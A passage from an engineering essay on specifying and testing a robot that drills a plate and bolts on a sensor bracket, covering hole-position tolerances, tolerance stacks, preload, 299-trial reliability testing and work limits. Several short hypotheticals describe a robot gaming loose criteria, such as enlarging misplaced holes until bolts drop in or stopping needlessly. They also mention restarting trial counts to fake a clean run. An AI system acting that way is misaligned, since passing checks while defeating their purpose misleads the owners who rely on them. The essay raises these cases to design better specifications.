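Even without such tricks, poor work can pass a loose criterion. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Control Paradigm for Construction Robotics*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) had a two-armed robot drill holes in a concrete panel, place a bracket and drive screws. A drilling trial counted as a success if the bit made a measurable hole without a jam, a safety stop or a timeout. The robot succeeded in 96 of 100 automatic trials, but the holes were on average 15 mm from their targets. The criterion suited the researchers, who were comparing ways to control the robot and reported the errors separately, but it wouldn't suit a buyer who needs four bolts to line up with a bracket.

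### How far a hole may be off

The bolts are 6.0 mm in diameter, and the holes in both the plate and the bracket are at least 6.6 mm. Each bolt passes through both parts into a nut, so it can shift sideways a little, and engineers call it a floating fastener. Zimmermann, in *Floating and Fixed Fasteners*, explains the rule for such bolts in the American drawing standard, ASME Y14.5. For the smallest permitted hole H and the largest bolt F, the centre of each hole may lie anywhere in a round zone of diameter

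T = H − F = 6.6 − 6.0 = 0.6 mm.

The centre may therefore be up to 0.3 mm from its true position, the exact place given on the drawing. A hole with a 3.3 mm radius that is 0.3 mm off still leaves 3.0 mm, the radius of the bolt, clear on every side of the true position. The same is true of the bracket, so the bolt passes through both parts even if their holes are off in opposite directions.

A cautious owner might ask for 0.1 mm instead. Suppose the robot's errors follow a normal curve with a standard deviation σ of 0.06 mm in each direction. The chance that a hole is more than r from its true position is then e^(−r²/2σ²), which is about four in a million for 0.3 mm and 25% for 0.1 mm. With four holes per plate, 68% of the plates would fail the tighter limit, although the bracket would bolt onto almost all of them. The tighter limit also wouldn't stop the sensor from moving sideways, because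 the bracket can slide 0.6 mm before the bolts stop it, even with perfectly placed holes. If that movement matters, the designer should add two close-fitting pins.

The bracket and plate needn't share the allowance equally. In *Floating fastener formula 1*, a question on an engineering forum, Tunalover asks what happens when the two parts have different holes and tolerances. The bolt still fits if the widths of the two zones add up to no more than the total clearance in the two holes, here 1.2 mm. If the owner buys brackets with holes in a 0.2 mm zone, the plate's zone can be 1.0 mm. This specification keeps 0.6 mm for each so that any conforming bracket will fit.

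The rule fails if the robot threads the plate's holes instead of using nuts, because a threaded hole fixes the bolt's position. The two parts then have to share one hole's clearance, and an equal split allows each hole to be at most 0.15 mm from true position. Zimmermann recommends threads where possible, to avoid having to hold a nut on the far side, so a robot could have a good reason to suggest them. The specification therefore has to require nuts.

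The specification must also state two details of "position". First, the zone is a cylinder through the full thickness of the plate, so a tilted hole can start inside it and end outside. Chen and colleagues' automatic drilling was on average 1.8 degrees from perpendicular, which would move the far end of a hole by 0.31 mm over a depth of 10 mm. Second, whether the bolts fit depends only on the holes' positions relative to each other. The whole pattern can shift by a millimetre without harming the sensor, so the pattern's location gets a separate, looser limit.

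### An upper limit on the holes

If the specification set only a lower limit on hole size, the robot could enlarge a misplaced hole until the bolt dropped in. A hole 1.5 mm out of position would need a diameter of 9 mm. An M6 bolt head is 10 mm across its flats, so without a washer it would rest on a rim about half a millimetre wide. NASA (2021) also warns in its standard for threaded fasteners that oversized holes can make bolts share a load unevenly.

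Industrial Press' *Machinery's Handbook, 31st Edition* (2020) gives 6.6 to 6.82 mm as the normal range of hole diameters for a 6 mm bolt. Two plug gauges can check whether a hole is within that range. Zimmermann notes that a drill usually cuts slightly oversize when new and undersize when worn, so a 6.7 mm drill is a safer choice than a 6.6 mm one.

### Three parts and one height

The sensor's height depends on the thicknesses of a spacer, the bracket and the sensor's housing, each within 0.1 mm of its nominal value. *Tolerance Stack Analysis Methods* (Scholz, 1995), a review written at Boeing, describes two basic ways to combine such tolerances.

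| Method | Calculation | Height tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 | ±0.3 mm |
| Root sum of squares | √(0.1² + 0.1² + 0.1²) | ±0.17 mm |

The worst-case figure holds as long as every part is within its limits. The smaller figure depends on errors partly cancelling out. If the thicknesses vary randomly and independently, each follows a normal curve centred on its nominal value, and 0.1 mm is three standard deviations, then 99.73% of assemblies fall within ±0.17 mm.

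According to Scholz, results in practice are usually not quite that good. One reason is that machines are rarely centred exactly. Suppose all three parts are on average 0.05 mm too thick and vary by another 0.05 mm either way. The offsets add to 0.15 mm, while the variation combines to √3 × 0.05 = 0.09 mm, so the sensor can be 0.24 mm too high. Parts from the same process may also err in the same direction. Scholz adds that the worst case is very unlikely unless someone deliberately picks the parts. A robot instructed to use up the thickest parts first would be picking them in this way.

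Here the sensor works anywhere within 0.3 mm of its nominal height, so the specification can use the worst-case method and doesn't need to control how the robot picks parts. If the sensor needed ±0.2 mm, the worst-case method would require a tolerance of ±0.067 mm on each part. The owner could keep ±0.1 mm by using the statistical method, but someone would have to measure samples and check that the processes stayed centred.

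### Accepting the holes and testing the joint

A camera measures the position errors with a standard uncertainty u of 0.03 mm. With the supplier's guard band of 1.65u, the robot may pass readings up to about 0.25 mm. If the limit were 0.1 mm, the highest passing reading would be 0.05 mm, and fewer than one plate in a hundred would pass. A different camera must guide the drill, because a calibration error in a shared camera would shift the holes and the measurements together.

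Preload, the tension in a tightened bolt, clamps the bracket, and checking the positions of the four holes doesn't measure it. Robots usually control torque instead, which NASA describes as the cheapest way to set preload and the least accurate. Suppose a torque of 8 newton-metres (N·m) produces an average preload of 6,700 newtons, the robot keeps the torque within 5%, and friction makes the preload vary by another 25%. By NASA's formulas, the highest preload is 6,700 × 1.05 × 1.25 ≈ 8,800 newtons. The lowest is 6,700 × 0.95 × 0.75 ≈ 4,800, or about 4,500 after a 5% loss as the metal surfaces settle. Two bolts can therefore both meet the torque specification while one clamps with almost twice the force of the other.

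Shaking can also loosen a bolt. *Fastener Retention Requirements and Practices in Spaceflight Hardware* (Dasgupta, 2004) lists NASA's rule that a safety-critical fastener needs two separate, verifiable locking features, at least one of them rated for vibration. Preload may count as one. A conveyor sensor is less critical, but a lock nut is a cheap second feature. The robot can check the nut by measuring its running torque, which is the torque needed to turn it before it touches the plate, and must then add that amount to the tightening torque. If the nut takes 2 N·m to turn and the robot stops at a total of 8 N·m, only 6 N·m goes into clamping.

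The owner then load-tests the bracket by pulling it sideways with 100 newtons, several times the force the shaking should produce. This will reveal a cracked bracket, but it is a weak test of tightness. With a friction coefficient of 0.2, one bolt clamping with 4,500 newtons can resist a sideways pull of 900 newtons, so the bracket would pass with the other three bolts loose.

The vibration test is more demanding. The owner paints a stripe across each nut and the plate, shakes the assembly for two hours at one and a half times the conveyor's measured vibration, and checks that no stripe has broken and that the sensor is still at the right height. The gauges are still necessary because a bracket in badly placed, enlarged holes might pass this test even if next year's replacement might not fit.

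### How many trials are enough

The owner wants the robot to succeed at least 99% of the time before it works without supervision. One trial is one attempt to assemble a complete bracket, and the attempt succeeds only if the robot meets every requirement, including the limits on how it works.

*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) shows why safety breaches and task failures should be counted together. The researchers tested controllers for simulated robots without looking inside them. One controller for a four-legged robot broke its safety limit in 99.8% of runs. When the researchers added noise to its sensor readings, the breaches fell to zero, but the controller failed its task in 93% of runs. A buyer who counted only breaches would have thought the noise made the controller safe.

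If the robot's true success rate is R and the trials are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is Rⁿ. To claim 99% with 95% confidence, the owner needs a run so long that a robot with a rate of exactly 99% would complete it no more than 5% of the time:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1.

The owner therefore needs 299 trials without a failure. Quality Digest gives the general formula, n = ln(1 − C)/ln(R), for confidence C and reliability R. The two percentages are easy to confuse. *Binomial Distribution*, a US Army report (Collins, 2010), states that 29 faultless runs give 90% confidence in 95% reliability, but they give 95% confidence in 90% reliability.

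A robot that is only just good enough will almost always fail this test.

| True success rate | Chance of 299 successes in a row |
|---|---|
| 98% | 0.2% |
| 99% | 5% |
| 99.5% | 22% |
| 99.9% | 74% |

The owner can instead plan 473 trials and allow one failure, which supports the same claim. A robot with a true rate of 99.9% would pass 92% of the time. But the owner has to choose the plan before testing starts, because anyone who restarts the count after each failure will eventually get a clean run by luck.

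Robot studies often use far fewer trials. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, calculates that 20 successes in 20 trials support a success rate of only 83.2%, using a slightly stricter kind of interval. Recording measurements can reduce the number of trials needed. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), another survey, describes a method that grades each attempt on its progress and detected a difference between robots in 18 trials, while pass/fail results needed 80. Similarly, the hole positions on the first 20 plates could reveal a drifting drill long before a hole fails, though they wouldn't show how often the robot drops a nut.

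The 299 trials support a claim about future work only if conditions stay the same. The success rate of Chen and colleagues' automatic drilling fell from 96% to 75% in dim light and to 42% with other objects moving nearby. In *CORE-RL*, the best controller for the four-legged robot failed in 0.8% of runs under normal conditions and in 91% with noisy sensors. More trials under normal conditions wouldn't have predicted these drops in performance.

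The trials may also not be independent. *Physical AI* points out that they may share a setup or an operator. If the robot makes all 299 brackets in one week with one drill and one batch of plates, a fault that appears only with a worn drill may never occur. The owner should spread the trials over several drills, batches and operators, and across the full range of workshop lighting. A new version of the AI model also changes the conditions, so the old result does not cover the new version.

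Shaking every bracket for two hours might take too long. If the owner instead shakes 29 of the 299, chosen at random, and all survive, that supports a 90% success rate on vibration. The 99% claim then covers only the other requirements.

### Limits while the robot works

The specification lists a few limits instead of using an impact measure, which would have to assign a penalty to every change to the workshop. One limit is on force. Chen and colleagues set a constant feed force of 30 newtons for their drill, and the controller stopped and retracted it if the motor current stayed above 5 amps for more than two seconds. The right force and current values depend on the drill and the material, so the owner should set them from test holes in the same plate.

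Contact with people has separate limits. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, from Germany's statutory accident insurers, explains that these limits are based on the onset of either pain or minor injury, depending on the risk, and that an instrument with human-like mechanical properties can check them. They suit an arm that might bump into someone, but a spinning drill can injure at a very low force, so the specification keeps people away while the robot drills. According to The Robot Report, the 2025 revision of ISO 10218 incorporated the rules for robots that work beside people, previously in a separate document, so the specification should name that edition.

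The boundary of the work area needs a margin because the robot takes time to stop. Chen and colleagues' emergency stop took about 120 milliseconds to act, and an arm moving at their contact speed limit of 80 mm per second travels about 10 mm before it does. For materials, the robot may use only what is in its tray and must account for anything left over.

Chen and colleagues also set an order of priority for the commands their robot might receive. An emergency stop came first, followed by the force and workspace limits, the operator's commands and finally the automatic controller's. The operator therefore couldn't push the drill past its force limit.

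In this specification, a stop during a trial counts as a failure unless the conditions were outside the stated range, and the owner, not the developer, decides whether they were. Counting every stop as a failure would give the developer a reason to build a robot that carries on when it should stop and ask, while counting none would allow a robot that stops needlessly to pass.

Only a named design engineer may grant a concession. If one hole is 0.35 mm out of position but 6.8 mm wide, it leaves a clear radius of 3.4 − 0.35 = 3.05 mm around the true position, so the bolt fits and the engineer could reasonably accept the plate. The robot may report the figures and ask for a concession, but it may not accept the plate or enlarge the hole. NASA likewise requires developers to submit a fastener plan to a technical authority early in a project, to make later disputes over verification less likely.

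### The finished specification

| Subject | Requirement | Left to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Hold the sensor facing the conveyor, 40 mm above the plate, for five years; a technician can remove it with hand tools | Anything the other rows don't cover |
| Hole position | Within 0.3 mm of true position relative to the other holes, through the full thickness; whole pattern within 1 mm of its place on the plate | None |
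| Hole size | 6.60 to 6.82 mm in both parts; no sharp edges | How sharp is too sharp |
| Sensor height | 40 ± 0.3 mm; each of three parts within 0.1 mm | None |
| Acceptance | Pass measured position errors up to 0.25 mm; separate camera with u = 0.03 mm | Whether u is still right as the camera ages |
| Fastening | Four M6 bolts with washers and lock nuts; 8 ± 0.4 N·m above running torque | None |
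| Functional test | 100 newtons sideways, then two hours of vibration; no nut turns and the height stays within limits | Whether two hours represents five years |
| Reliability | 299 complete trials without failure; vibration test on 29 chosen at random | Whether future conditions match; which stops to excuse |
| Force | Drill force and motor current within limits set from test holes | How much margin to add |
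| Area | Nobody inside the fence during drilling; arm stays 20 mm from cables and other equipment | Whether the list of equipment is complete |
| Materials | Only parts from the tray; no glue, no threads cut in the plate | None |
| Stopping | Stop and report after a jam, a missing part, a failed measurement, light outside the tested range, movement in the area or conflicting instructions | Whether two instructions conflict |
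| Concessions | Named design engineer, in writing, for one plate | Whether to grant one |

An owner who needs only one bracket can leave out the reliability row, watch the robot work and inspect the result. The 299 trials are worthwhile when the robot will make thousands of brackets with nobody watching.
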